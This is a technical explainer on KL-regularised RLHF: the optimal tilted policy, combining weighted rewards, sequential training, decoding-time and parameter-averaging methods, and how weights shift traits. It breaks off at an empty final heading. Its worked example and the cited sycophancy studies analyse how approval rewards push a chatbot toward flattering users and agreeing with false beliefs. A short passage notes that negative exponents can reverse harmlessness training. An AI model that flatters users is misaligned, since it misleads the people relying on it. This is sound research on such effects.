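# How auxiliary reward weights tilt the optimal policy in KL-regularised RLHF

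## The objective and the policy that maximises it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models in which the model writes answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the highly graded answers more likely. It usually follows training on a large body of text and then supervised training on examples of good answers. The grade, or reward, often combines several scores. A developer may start with a term for quality, add terms for length, format, style or user approval, and give each a weight. Most versions of RLHF also penalise the model for moving away from the version that entered the training. A short formula gives the behaviour that maximises reward minus penalty, and shows how that behaviour changes when a weight changes. The main difficulty is knowing when a real model comes close to that behaviour.

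### Policy, reward and reference

The prompt, x, is the text a user sends, and the response, y, is the model's complete answer. A language model produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, π(y|x). The mathematics treats the model only as this probability distribution over responses to each prompt, which is called a policy in reinforcement learning.

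The reward r(x,y) is a number for each pair of prompt and response. It can come from a simple program, such as a word counter, but in RLHF the main part usually comes from a reward model, a second neural network that predicts human judgements. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed labellers four continuations of a text, asked them to pick the best, and trained the network to predict their choice. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a popular variant for pairs, the Bradley-Terry model, in which people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Because this probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, the comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scale for any prompt. This is harmless because adding the same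 constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy.

The reference policy, π_ref, is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

If the reference gives some response half of the time and the policy gives it every time, the divergence is log 2, about 0.69. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree on every response and positive otherwise. Swapping the distributions changes the value, so it is not strictly a distance. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that this order, with the policy first, heavily penalises putting substantial probability where the reference puts little. If the policy ever gives a response that the reference never gives, the divergence is infinite.

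Training then looks for the policy with the highest value of

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where E[r(x,y)] is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The KL coefficient β is the price of divergence: at β = 0.5, each unit of divergence has to bring in half a point of extra reward to pay for itself. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 include a penalty of this kind.

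According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty keeps the responses varied and keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their experiments on writing style, it also had to keep the text coherent, because the labellers judged only style. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, add that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. This would happen even with a perfect reward model, because any probability on a lower-scoring response reduces the average reward.

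### Deriving the optimum

For a single prompt, both terms of the objective are averages over the policy's responses, so they merge into one:

J(π) = E[r(x,y) − β log (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))] = −β E[log (π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)))]

The denominator on the right looks like a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum Z(x),

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

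and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Substituting π* into the objective leaves a log Z(x) over, and the result is

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the only policy that maximises the objective, and the maximum is β log Z(x). Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, stresses that the proof needs no calculus, only the fact that KL is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions. The identity also shows that any other policy π falls short of the maximum by β KL(π‖π*).

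The optimal policy is the reference tilted by r/β, meaning that the reference is multiplied by exp(r/β) and renormalised. Korbak and colleagues read the same expression as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof with y as an agent's entire sequence of states instead of a single chat answer. The derivation is the same whether r is one score or a weighted sum of several.

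### The feedback example

To illustrate the formula, suppose a user asks a chatbot about a weak business plan and the model has only three possible responses. The candid one names the flaws, the mixed one softens them, and the flattering one praises the plan. For now, the only reward is quality, q. The flattering response might please the user most, but the reward does not yet include user approval. The calculation below uses β = 0.5.

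| Response | Reference | Quality q | exp(q/β) | Reference × exp(q/β) | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.50 | 1.0 | 7.39 | 3.69 | 0.72 |
| Mixed | 0.40 | 0.6 | 3.32 | 1.33 | 0.26 |
| Flattering | 0.10 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The fifth column sums to Z = 5.12, and dividing each entry by Z gives the last column. The optimal policy has an average quality of 0.88 and a penalty of 0.06 for a divergence of 0.12, so it scores about 0.82. The reference policy scores 0.74. A policy that is always candid has the full quality of 1.0 but a divergence penalty of 0.35, so it scores 0.65, less than the reference.

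The mixed response has a fairly high reward, but its probability falls from 0.40 to 0.26 because its factor of 3.32 is smaller than Z. In general, a response gains probability when its reward exceeds β log Z(x), here 0.82, and loses probability when its reward is lower. This threshold lies between the reference policy's average reward (0.74) and the best available reward (1.0). Because the threshold depends on which other responses were likely under the reference policy, the same reward can raise a response's probability on one prompt and lower it on another.

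### The normaliser and the log-odds

Z(x) is easy to add up for three responses but not for real text. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues had a model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens write 24-token continuations, so the sum for each prompt would have more than 10^112 terms. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation.

Comparisons between two responses to the same prompt avoid the problem. Both probabilities have the same Z(x) underneath, so it cancels in their ratio. Taking logarithms gives the log-odds form:

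log [π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x)] = log [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] + [r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)] / β

The log-odds between two responses are the sum of a term from the reference and a term from the reward, and neither depends on the other. In the example, the reference favours the candid response over the flattering one by 5 to 1, a log-odds of 1.61. Quality adds (1 − 0)/0.5 = 2, giving a total of 3.61, or odds of about 37 to 1. A fourth possible response would change all three probabilities in the table, but the odds would stay at 37 to 1 as long as the reference still favoured the candid response over the flattering one by 5 to 1.

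Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the optimal policy, because the policy depends only on the differences in reward between those responses. Rafailov and colleagues prove this as a lemma. Human comparisons determine only these differences, so they leave the reward model's zero point undetermined, but the choice of zero point does not affect the optimal policy.

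When two responses have equal rewards, the optimal policy preserves the ratio of their probabilities under the reference policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) uses this property as a benchmark for diversity. In its toy problem with 100 possible actions, two separate regions had equal rewards. A policy trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, covered both regions at every positive β. The method the paper studies collapsed onto the region that the starting policy slightly favoured, and no KL penalty to the starting policy prevented this. The GRPO result fits the formula, although a problem with 100 actions is much simpler than language.

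The formula tilts the probabilities of whole responses rather than individual tokens, so the probability of a first token under π* depends on the rewards of every response that begins with it. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, work through the case where the reward is the log-probability that the reference assigns to a response. The optimum is then the reference raised to the power 1 + 1/β and renormalised. They prove that applying the same power to each next-token distribution gives different odds between two candidate tokens than the optimum does, unless the continuations after both have equal Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is.

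### Where the formula comes from

Physicists know the exponential form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists used it well before language-model researchers did. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Todorov studied a controller that rescales a system's transition probabilities and incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled versions. Given the value of each state, the best control has an analytic solution. *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* (Todorov, 2014) writes the total penalty at each step as q(x) + KL(u‖p), where the first term depends on the state and the second on how far the controller changes the transition probabilities. This is the RLHF objective with the sign reversed and β set to 1. Dymetman credits Kappen (2005) with reaching related results separately through path integral control.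 *Kullback-Leibler control for discrete-time nonlinear systems* (2022) explains that this method can approximate the best control by sampling the uncontrolled process. Ziebart (2010) derived the form in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the special case where the reference is uniform and the KL penalty becomes a bonus for randomness. Ziegler and colleagues stated the optimum for language models in 2019, and Korbak and colleagues gave it the Bayesian interpretation in 2022. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward, r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x), and substituted it into the Bradley-Terry model. Z(x) cancels there too, which let them train a policy directly on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Dymetman thinks language-model researchers largely rediscovered the result on their own, which seems a little strong, since the Korbak and Rafailov papers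 both cite earlier work on control.

### Three idealisations

The derivation searches over every possible distribution, but a neural network of fixed size can produce only some of them, and Korbak and colleagues point out that π* may not be one of these. The best policy the network can reach is then the one with the smallest divergence from π*, because J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). As Lambert explains, KL divergence in this direction penalises a policy much more for producing responses that are unlikely under π* than for omitting responses that are likely under it. A restricted network can therefore score well while concentrating on one cluster of good responses and dropping another that π* includes.

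The formula also describes the end point of training, but training may stop before reaching it. Ziegler and colleagues measured this gap using a model with 124 million parameters and a reward they knew in full, a classifier's log-odds that a passage reads as a positive review. They estimated the optimal policy's expected reward by drawing many continuations from the reference and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After 2 million training continuations, the number in their main experiments, the trained policy's reward was clearly below the optimum at the same divergence; longer training closed most of the gap. The check covers one reward, and only moderate divergences because the reweighting would have needed too many samples at larger ones. Nicolicioiu and colleagues concede that developers rarely train models to convergence and do not always include an explicit KL penalty. They still think the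 formula is a reasonable model, because training starts at the reference and the policy typically stays near it. However, a policy can stay near the reference and still have moved in a different direction from π*. Some training code also rescales the rewards or varies β as it runs, so the r and β in the formula differ from those the developer specified.

The derivation solves for the optimal policy on each prompt separately. Real training maximises an average over many prompts, and as Tomihari and Sato make explicit in their version, this average splits into independent problems only if the policy is free to take any form on each prompt. A network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training it to be candid about business plans may also change how it talks about poems. Prompts that never occur in training add nothing to the average, so the objective does not favour any response to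 them over another.

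## How several weighted rewards combine in one policy

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of k terms:

R(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + ... + w_k r_k(x,y)

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the optimal policy has one factor for each term:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((w_1/β) r_1(x,y)) · ... · exp((w_k/β) r_k(x,y)) / Z(x)

Each reward term multiplies the reference policy by its own factor, exp(w_i r_i/β), and a single normaliser applies to the product. The effective weight of a term is w_i/β, the coefficient of r_i in the exponent. It depends on β as well as on the nominal weight w_i, which the developer writes into the reward function. A nominal weight of 1 gives an effective weight of 2 at β = 0.5 and 20 at β = 0.05.

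In log-odds form the contributions simply add up:

log [π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x)] = log [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] + Σ_i (w_i/β) [r_i(x,y₁) − r_i(x,y₂)]

Each reward term shifts the log-odds between two responses by its effective weight times the difference between their scores on that term, regardless of the other terms. Its effect on the probability of a single response also depends on the other terms, because they all enter the normalising constant Z(x).

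### Adding approval to the feedback example

Suppose the chatbot's developer adds a user-approval term, a, to the quality reward. The candid answer to the weak business plan scores 0 on approval, the mixed answer 0.7, and the flattering answer 1. The weight on quality stays at 1, and β stays at 0.5.

| Approval weight | Effective weight of approval | Candid | Mixed | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
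| 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

At an approval weight of 1, the candid and flattering responses have the same total reward, 1.0, so the odds in favour of candour are 5 to 1, as in the reference policy, down from 37 to 1 without approval. Each further unit of weight multiplies the odds in favour of flattery by e², about 7.4, and the two responses become equally likely at a weight of 1.8.

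As the weight on approval rises, the mixed response first gains probability and then loses it. Its approval score is 0.7 higher than the candid response's and only 0.3 lower than the flattering one's. Because the second gap is small, each extra unit of weight multiplies the odds of the flattering response over the mixed one by only 1.8, and the flattering response becomes the most likely only at a weight of about 4.3. A developer who watched only for outright flattery would see little at a weight of 1, although the candid response would already have lost almost half of its probability to the mixed one.

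### Effective weights as coordinates

Statisticians call a set of distributions of this form an exponential family. In Dymetman's notation, each member is a base distribution multiplied by exp(λ·φ(y)) and renormalised, where φ(y) is a list of numbers describing y (the sufficient statistics) and λ is a list of coefficients (the natural parameters). Here the base distribution is π_ref, the statistics are the reward terms, and the parameters are the effective weights, λ_i = w_i/β. Setting every λ_i to zero gives π_ref.

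Some known results about this family therefore apply to RLHF. Dymetman proves that a member of the family has the smallest KL divergence from the base among all distributions with the same averages of φ. No policy can therefore match the optimal policy's average score on every reward term and stay closer to the reference. Also, raising one member to the power t and another to the power 1 − t, multiplying them and renormalising gives a third member, whose effective weights are the averages of theirs, weighted by t and 1 − t. Combining the reward terms non-linearly, such as by taking the lowest score, generally gives an optimal policy outside the family.

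### Changes that leave the optimum alone

The optimal policy depends on the weights and β only through the ratios w_i/β, so multiplying every weight and β by the same positive number leaves it unchanged. For example, weights of 1 and 2 at β = 0.5 give the same optimum as weights of 10 and 20 at β = 5. A developer with k reward terms therefore sets k + 1 numbers, one of which is redundant, and a report that gives the weights without β doesn't specify the optimal policy. The gradients grow with the common factor, so a training run may still behave differently.

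As with a single reward, adding the same constant to every response's score on a prompt does not change the optimal policy. Each reward term can have its own constant.

Two rewards that are linear functions of each other act as one. If r_2 = c·r_1 + d, with the same c on all prompts, then w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 equals (w_1 + c·w_2) r_1 plus a constant, and only the combined weight w_1 + c·w_2 affects the policy. If c is negative, the two terms work against each other and can cancel. If approval in the feedback example were exactly 1 − q, the three responses would score 0, 0.4 and 1 on it, and an approval weight of 1 would restore the reference policy of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The actual scores differ only for the mixed response, which gets 0.7 instead of 0.4, and this extra 0.3 is the only reason it comes out ahead at a weight of 1. In exponential-family terms, linearly dependent rewards mean that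 different parameters describe the same policy, so nobody could recover the separate weights from the optimal policy's behaviour.

Rescaling a single term does matter, because multiplying its scores by ten has the same effect as multiplying its weight by ten. In *Swiss-Knife*, Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) use a weighted sum of three separately trained rewards to help choose among candidate continuations while the model writes, rather than to train a policy. The typical spread of the scores within a batch of candidates was 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. They calculated that with equal nominal weights honesty would have 8.9% of the influence instead of a third. When they removed the step that equalises the spreads, honesty as judged by another language model fell by 0.246 on a scale from 0 to 1, while safety hardly changed. Removing the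 step also put a later stage of the system out of scale, so the unequal spreads may not account for the entire drop.

### Training on one term at a time

The factors can be multiplied in any order, so a developer can apply them in separate training runs. The first run tilts π_ref by (w_1/β) r_1. The second uses the resulting policy as its reference and tilts it by (w_2/β) r_2. After renormalising, the result is the optimal policy for both weighted rewards together.

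In the feedback example, training on quality alone gives probabilities of 0.72, 0.26 and 0.02. Multiplying these by the approval factors for a weight of 1 (1, 4.06 and 7.39) and renormalising gives 0.38, 0.55 and 0.08, as in the table. Training on approval first gives 0.17, 0.57 and 0.26, and multiplying these by the quality factors and renormalising gives the same final probabilities.

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) built a training method on this property in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*. They maximise helpfulness minus the KL penalty, while keeping average safety above a threshold. The standard technique turns this constraint into an additional reward term λg, where g is the safety score and λ is its weight. They prove that the solution is the helpfulness-trained policy tilted by (λ/β)g. A second run can therefore train on g alone, with the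 helpfulness-trained policy as its reference and β/λ as its KL coefficient. Training in two runs lets a developer use different data and algorithms for helpfulness and safety, and start from a model that somebody else has already trained.

The second run has to penalise divergence from the first run's policy. If it starts from that policy but still penalises divergence from the original reference, its optimum is π_ref tilted by the second term alone. Errors from the first run also carry over. If the first run leaves the odds between two responses off by a factor of three, a perfect second run leaves them off by the same factor. Wachi and colleagues point out that the result depends on the reverse KL penalty that RLHF normally uses, because other divergences don't turn a sum of rewards into a product.

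Wachi and colleagues ran their experiments on Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 as the judge. Training for helpfulness and then for safety made the answers much safer and slightly less helpful. Reversing the order mostly gave comparable models. The difference was most noticeable when safety came first and the second run used a coefficient of 0.01, which they suspect was due to the network's limited capacity or imperfect optimisation. Another possible reason is that the two orders had different effective weights. The first run used a coefficient of 0.1 when it trained helpfulness and 0.01 when it trained safety. With 0.01 in the second run, the effective weights are therefore 10 for helpfulness and 100 for safety when helpfulness comes first, but 100 for both when safety comes first. The optimal policies for these weights differ, so a gap between the two models wouldn't count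 against the theory.

### Multiplying separately trained policies

The runs don't even need to happen in sequence. Suppose a developer trains one policy π_i for each reward r_i, always from the same reference and with the same β. Such single-reward models often go by the name of experts. Up to a constant for each prompt, r_i/β equals log(π_i/π_ref), and substituting this into the product form gives

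π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · Π_i [π_i(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]^(w_i)

If the weights sum to one, the reference cancels and the joint optimum is a weighted geometric mean of the experts, Π_i π_i^(w_i), renormalised. In the feedback example, the quality expert (0.72, 0.26, 0.02) and the approval expert (0.17, 0.57, 0.26), each with a weight of one half, combine into (0.44, 0.47, 0.09). This differs from the table's row for approval weight 1 because both rewards have half the effective weight they had there. Reproducing that row requires multiplying the two experts, each with a weight of one, and dividing by the reference once.

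The geometric mean also arises when the objective penalises divergence from several reference models. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) studies an objective with a weighted sum of KL penalties, one per reference. The exact optimum is the normalised weighted geometric mean of the references, tilted by the reward. If the reward is zero, the optimum is the geometric mean itself, so multiplying experts in this way gives the policy with the smallest weighted average KL divergence from them.

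Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, turned the product into a method called multi-objective decoding (MOD). At each step, MOD computes every expert's next-token probabilities, combines them using the chosen exponents, and picks the token with the highest result. Changing the trade-off requires only new exponents and no training, but all the experts have to run at once.

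The formula applies to whole responses, but MOD works token by token, which can lead to a poor choice. In a made-up example, one expert gives response A1 a probability of 0.79, A2 0.01 and B 0.20, and the other swaps the figures for A1 and A2. With equal weights, the geometric mean gives B a probability of 0.53 and A1 and A2 0.24 each, because B is the only response that isn't very unlikely under either expert. But both experts begin with A 80% of the time, so a token-by-token rule picks A and then chooses between two continuations, each of which is very unlikely under one expert. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that token-level decoding may degrade the results. Because their rule always takes the top token, it produces a single response per prompt instead of a distribution, and they could not measure its KL divergence from the reference.

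Imperfect experts are another source of error. Suppose that, for every response, each expert's log-probability is within L of its own optimum's. With non-negative weights that sum to one, the exponents contribute an error of at most L and the normaliser at most another L, so the divergence of the product from the joint optimum is at most 2L. The shortfall in the objective is β times this divergence, so it is at most 2βL. Shi and colleagues prove a similar bound, 2·exp(C)·L, where C limits the divergence of the reference from the experts and from their optima. Both bounds are weak for long answers, because L covers the worst response and small errors in token probabilities add up.

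On summarising Reddit posts with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, MOD generally achieved better trade-offs between summary quality and faithfulness than policies trained directly on the weighted sum. On an assistant task, it did worse than direct training when balancing harmlessness against humour. The exponents can be negative as long as they sum to one. With exponents of 5 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness, the harmlessness score fell to −14.88, from −8.26 for the helpfulness expert alone, and the answers remained fluent. This is a useful check on the product form, since no expert had been trained to be harmful, but it also means that anyone with access to a harmlessness expert and a second model can reverse the effect of the harmlessness training.

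### Averaging parameters instead

Running several models for every token takes a lot of compute. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) proposed averaging the experts' parameters, θ = Σ_i λ_i θ_i, where λ_i is now a mixing coefficient, which leaves a single network to run. This matches the geometric mean only in special cases. Shi and colleagues describe one in which the experts differ only in a final linear layer, so averaging that layer's parameters averages the logits (the unnormalised log-probabilities of the next token), as MOD does. In general, the logits are not a linear function of the parameters. An attention layer, for instance, multiplies two matrices. Flipping the sign of both leaves its output unchanged, but averaging the flipped matrices with the originals gives zero. This shows that two networks with identical behaviour can have a useless average, although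 fine-tuning from a common start is unlikely to produce this exact case.

Rame and colleagues rely on two working hypotheses. One is that the averaged network scores at least as high on every reward as the corresponding average of the experts' scores. The other is that the averaged networks cover the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot gain on one reward without losing on another. They prove that both hold approximately when the rewards are quadratic functions of the parameters and their curvatures line up. They consider this simplification reasonable as long as fine-tuning keeps the parameters close together. Shi and colleagues show by counterexample that, under the usual KL penalty, there are rewards and a network for which no average of the experts is optimal. This rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show how large the loss is in an ordinary language model.

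The first measurements suggested a small gap between averaged networks ("soups") and policies trained directly on weighted sums of rewards. Rame and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B to summarise texts with two reward models, one for completeness and one for factual accuracy. They measured the area between each method's front and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. On news articles, the area was 0.367 for soups and 0.340 for direct training. On Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for soups and 1.186 for direct training. Shi and colleagues found a wider gap between soups and MOD. With three equally weighted objectives, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than the averaged network's. With weights of 5 and −4, the averaged network just repeated one word.

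The choice of models to average also matters. Wachi and colleagues averaged a helpfulness-trained model with a copy they had trained further on safety, using a deliberately high safety weight. This worked better than averaging a model trained only on helpfulness with one trained only on safety. The product form could explain this if parameter averaging roughly approximates the geometric mean. Both models in the first pair have the full effective weight on helpfulness, so any mixture of them keeps that weight and varies only the safety weight, whereas averaging the single-purpose models reduces both weights.

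### Two tests from 2026

Newer comparisons are less favourable to both shortcuts, but each comes from researchers proposing a rival method. Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) tested rewarded soups and MOD on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in *Evolutionary Soups*. On a task that sets helpfulness against safety, the results of both methods lay on a single curve between the two experts, while the new method and policies retrained for each weighting reached a wider range of trade-offs. The formula gives a single curve for two experts because weights that sum to one leave only one number to vary. But at a fixed β, ideal retraining would follow the same curve, so the wider range from retraining means that some of the policies were not at their optimum or that the runs differed in some other way. The comparison plots only rewards, so it can't show whether the wider range came with more divergence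 from the reference. MOD and the retrained policies also had only one run each.

Kong and colleagues also tested the common practice of setting the mixing coefficients equal to the desired reward weights. On summarisation, this lost up to 24.7% of the attainable utility. Their utility has no KL penalty, so part of the loss may come from measuring a different objective, but Shi and colleagues had already argued from theory that the best coefficients for a soup need not equal the reward weights.

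Karmakar and colleagues report the worst results for MOD. They tested Qwen2.5-7B with seven weightings of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, using a single language model as judge. On a combined score that penalises imbalance between quality, safety and honesty, rewarded soups averaged 0.708 and MOD 0.474, both below the unmodified base model's 0.750. MOD refused 66.6% of the prompts.

When all the weight is on one objective, both methods should reduce to the same expert. But Karmakar and colleagues report 0.688 for soups and 0.494 for MOD with all the weight on helpfulness, and 0.720 and 0.458 with all of it on honesty. With a single expert there is nothing to multiply or average, so the gap must come from the implementation or the decoding settings. MOD's low score is therefore weak evidence about the product form. The soups' worst result, 0.543, came with all the weight on harmlessness,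 so it was caused by the expert rather than by averaging. With equal weights, the averaged network scored 0.763, better than any of the three experts and slightly better than the base model.

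## How behaviour responds when one weight changes

When the approval weight in the feedback example rises, the candid response becomes less likely and the mixed response at first becomes more likely. One formula gives the direction and speed of such changes for any reward term and any measurable trait of the responses.

### The response formula

Let f(y) be any number that someone can compute from a response, such as its length, or 1 if it contains an apology and 0 if it doesn't. For one prompt, the optimal policy has the log-probabilities

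log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + Σ_j (w_j/β) r_j(x,y) − log Z(x)

Now differentiate with respect to one weight, w_i. The sum contributes r_i(x,y)/β. The derivative of log Z(x) is E[r_i]/β, the average of r_i/β under the optimal policy, because each response counts in proportion to its share of Z(x), which is its probability. This gives

d log π*(y|x) / dw_i = (r_i(x,y) − E[r_i]) / β

A response therefore gains probability when it scores above the policy's current average on term i, and loses probability when it scores below. Multiplying by f(y) π*(y|x) and adding up over all responses gives the response formula:

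dE[f]/dw_i = Cov(f, r_i) / β

The covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their own averages, so it is positive when f and r_i tend to be high together. It is computed over responses from the current optimal policy, so it changes as the weights change. For example, the mixed response scores 0.7 on approval, while the policy's average is 0.20 at an approval weight of 0, so increasing the weight from there makes the mixed response more likely. Its probability peaks at 71% at a weight of about 2.2, where the average approval reaches 0.7, and falls if the weight increases further.

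With many prompts, the change in the overall average of f is the average of the covariances within each prompt, so differences between prompts don't affect it. Suppose answers about code use more bullet points than answers about poetry and also score higher. Bullet points and scores would then be correlated across all the answers, but raising the weight adds bullet points only if bulleted answers outscore other answers to the same prompt.

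### Effects on the term itself

When f = r_i, the covariance is the variance of r_i, so the average of r_i changes at the rate Var(r_i)/β. A variance is never negative, so raising a term's weight never lowers that term's average. Dymetman reaches the same result through the log of the normaliser, a convex function of the effective weights whose slopes are the average scores.

The result doesn't need the closed form. Suppose a network reaches its best possible policy at weight w, with average score m on the term, and does so again at weight w′, with average m′. Each policy does at least as well as the other on the full objective at its own weight, and adding these two inequalities gives (w′ − w)(m′ − m) ≥ 0. So raising a term's weight can't lower its average score, even if the network can't represent π*, as long as both runs find the network's best policy. If the average drops on the training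 prompts, either a run fell short of that policy or something besides the weight changed.

In the feedback example, with a quality weight of 1, the averages and their rates of change per unit of approval weight are:

| Approval weight | Average approval | Rate of change | Average quality | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.71 | −0.19 |
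| 2 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.54 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.33 | −0.09 |

### Traits that nobody rewarded

The formula holds for any f, so a trait can change even if the reward doesn't include it. Suppose the mixed and flattering responses open with a compliment and the candid one doesn't. No reward term measures compliments, but the responses that open with one score higher on approval. Raising the approval weight from 0 to 1 therefore increases the share of responses that open with a compliment from 28% to 62%.

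In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) apply this reasoning to sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a false belief the user has signalled. For a trait that is either present or absent, its covariance with the score is p(1 − p)g, where p is the probability of the trait and g is the average score of responses with it minus the average score of those without it. So under weak optimisation, agreement becomes more common when agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones.

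Shapira and colleagues measured the gap on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first one. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses under instructions to endorse the mistake and 64 under instructions to correct it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then drew several responses per prompt from an ordinary instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they drew more responses, agreement became more common on prompts where the agreeing responses had scored higher and less common on the others, even though the gaps were measured on another model's responses.

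Shapira and colleagues prove a similar covariance formula for keeping the best of N draws, but this method does not produce the KL-regularised optimum. The test therefore supports the predicted direction but gives little evidence about the size of the effect. For a model trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, they compared only the overall rate of agreement, which was higher after training than before.

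### Cross-effects are equal

Covariance is symmetric, so the effect of weight i on the average of reward term j equals the effect of weight j on the average of reward term i. With both weights at 1 in the feedback example, adding 0.1 to the approval weight lowers average quality by 0.019, and adding 0.1 to the quality weight lowers average approval by 0.019.

The equality holds for small changes from the same starting weights, when each term's average is measured in its raw units. A developer who has measured how extra weight on safety affects helpfulness can therefore predict how extra weight on helpfulness would affect safety. If a second training run gives a very different figure, the policies are probably not close to their optima, or the training code has changed the weights.

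### Why the response fades

As the weight on a term grows, the policy concentrates on responses that score high on it. The variance of that score eventually shrinks, so adding more weight raises the average score by less. This decline may not start immediately. In the example, average approval rises fastest at a weight of about 0.7, when the policy still splits its probability between candid and mixed responses. By a weight of 4, the candid response has almost no probability, and the other two differ by only 0.3 in approval.

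A policy can also start with little variation. Shapira and colleagues point out that p(1 − p) is close to zero when a model is sure of its own knowledge regardless of what the user believes, and say this effectively eliminates the amplification. This claim is too strong for large weights, because a small p(1 − p) doesn't slow the change in log-odds. If every agreeing response scores one point more than every correcting one, a 0.1% probability of agreement rises to 0.7% at an effective weight of 2 and 52% at an effective weight of 7.

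*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) shows how much the reference policy matters in a toy problem with eight possible outputs. Phan and colleagues kept the reference, the reward range and the strength of the tilt fixed and changed only which outputs received high rewards. The optimal policy diverged much further from the reference when the high rewards went to rare outputs than when they went to common ones.

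### Large changes and break-even weights

The response formula describes small changes. For a change of any size, Δw, Shapira and colleagues' main theorem gives an exact version:

E_new[f] − E_old[f] = Cov(f, exp(Δw r_i/β)) / E[exp(Δw r_i/β)]

The covariance and the average on the right are computed under the old policy. The proof covers a tilt away from the reference, but the result carries over to any optimal policy because successive tilts multiply. The exponential gives the highest scores great influence, so a large change in weight can move a trait in the opposite direction from a small one. Suppose half of a model's responses agree with the user and half correct the user. All the correcting responses score 1, while 99% of the agreeing ones score 0 and the remaining 1% score 5. The agreeing responses have the lower average, and an effective weight of 0.5 reduces agreement from 50% to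 40%. An effective weight of 2 raises agreement to 97%, almost all of it from the few agreeing responses that score 5. A developer who tested only the small weight would wrongly expect the large one to reduce agreement too.

For two particular responses there is no such reversal, because their log-odds change in a straight line as the weight changes. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the break-even weight, at which y₂ catches up with y₁:

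w_i = [β log(π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) + Σ_{j≠i} w_j (r_j(x,y₁) − r_j(x,y₂))] / [r_i(x,y₂) − r_i(x,y₁)]

The numerator is y₁'s lead over y₂ from the reference policy and the other reward terms, and the denominator is y₂'s advantage on term i. For the candid and flattering responses, the reference policy contributes 0.5 × log 5 = 0.80, quality contributes 1, and the flattering response's advantage in approval is 1, which gives the earlier figure of about 1.8. At that weight, the candid and flattering responses each have a probability of 15%, and the mixed response has 69%. Without a KL penalty, the break-even weight would be 1.

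The break-even weight differs between prompts. As a developer raises the weight, flattery overtakes candour on one prompt after another, so the average rate of flattery can rise smoothly even if it jumps abruptly on some prompts.

### Weights as the prices of constraints

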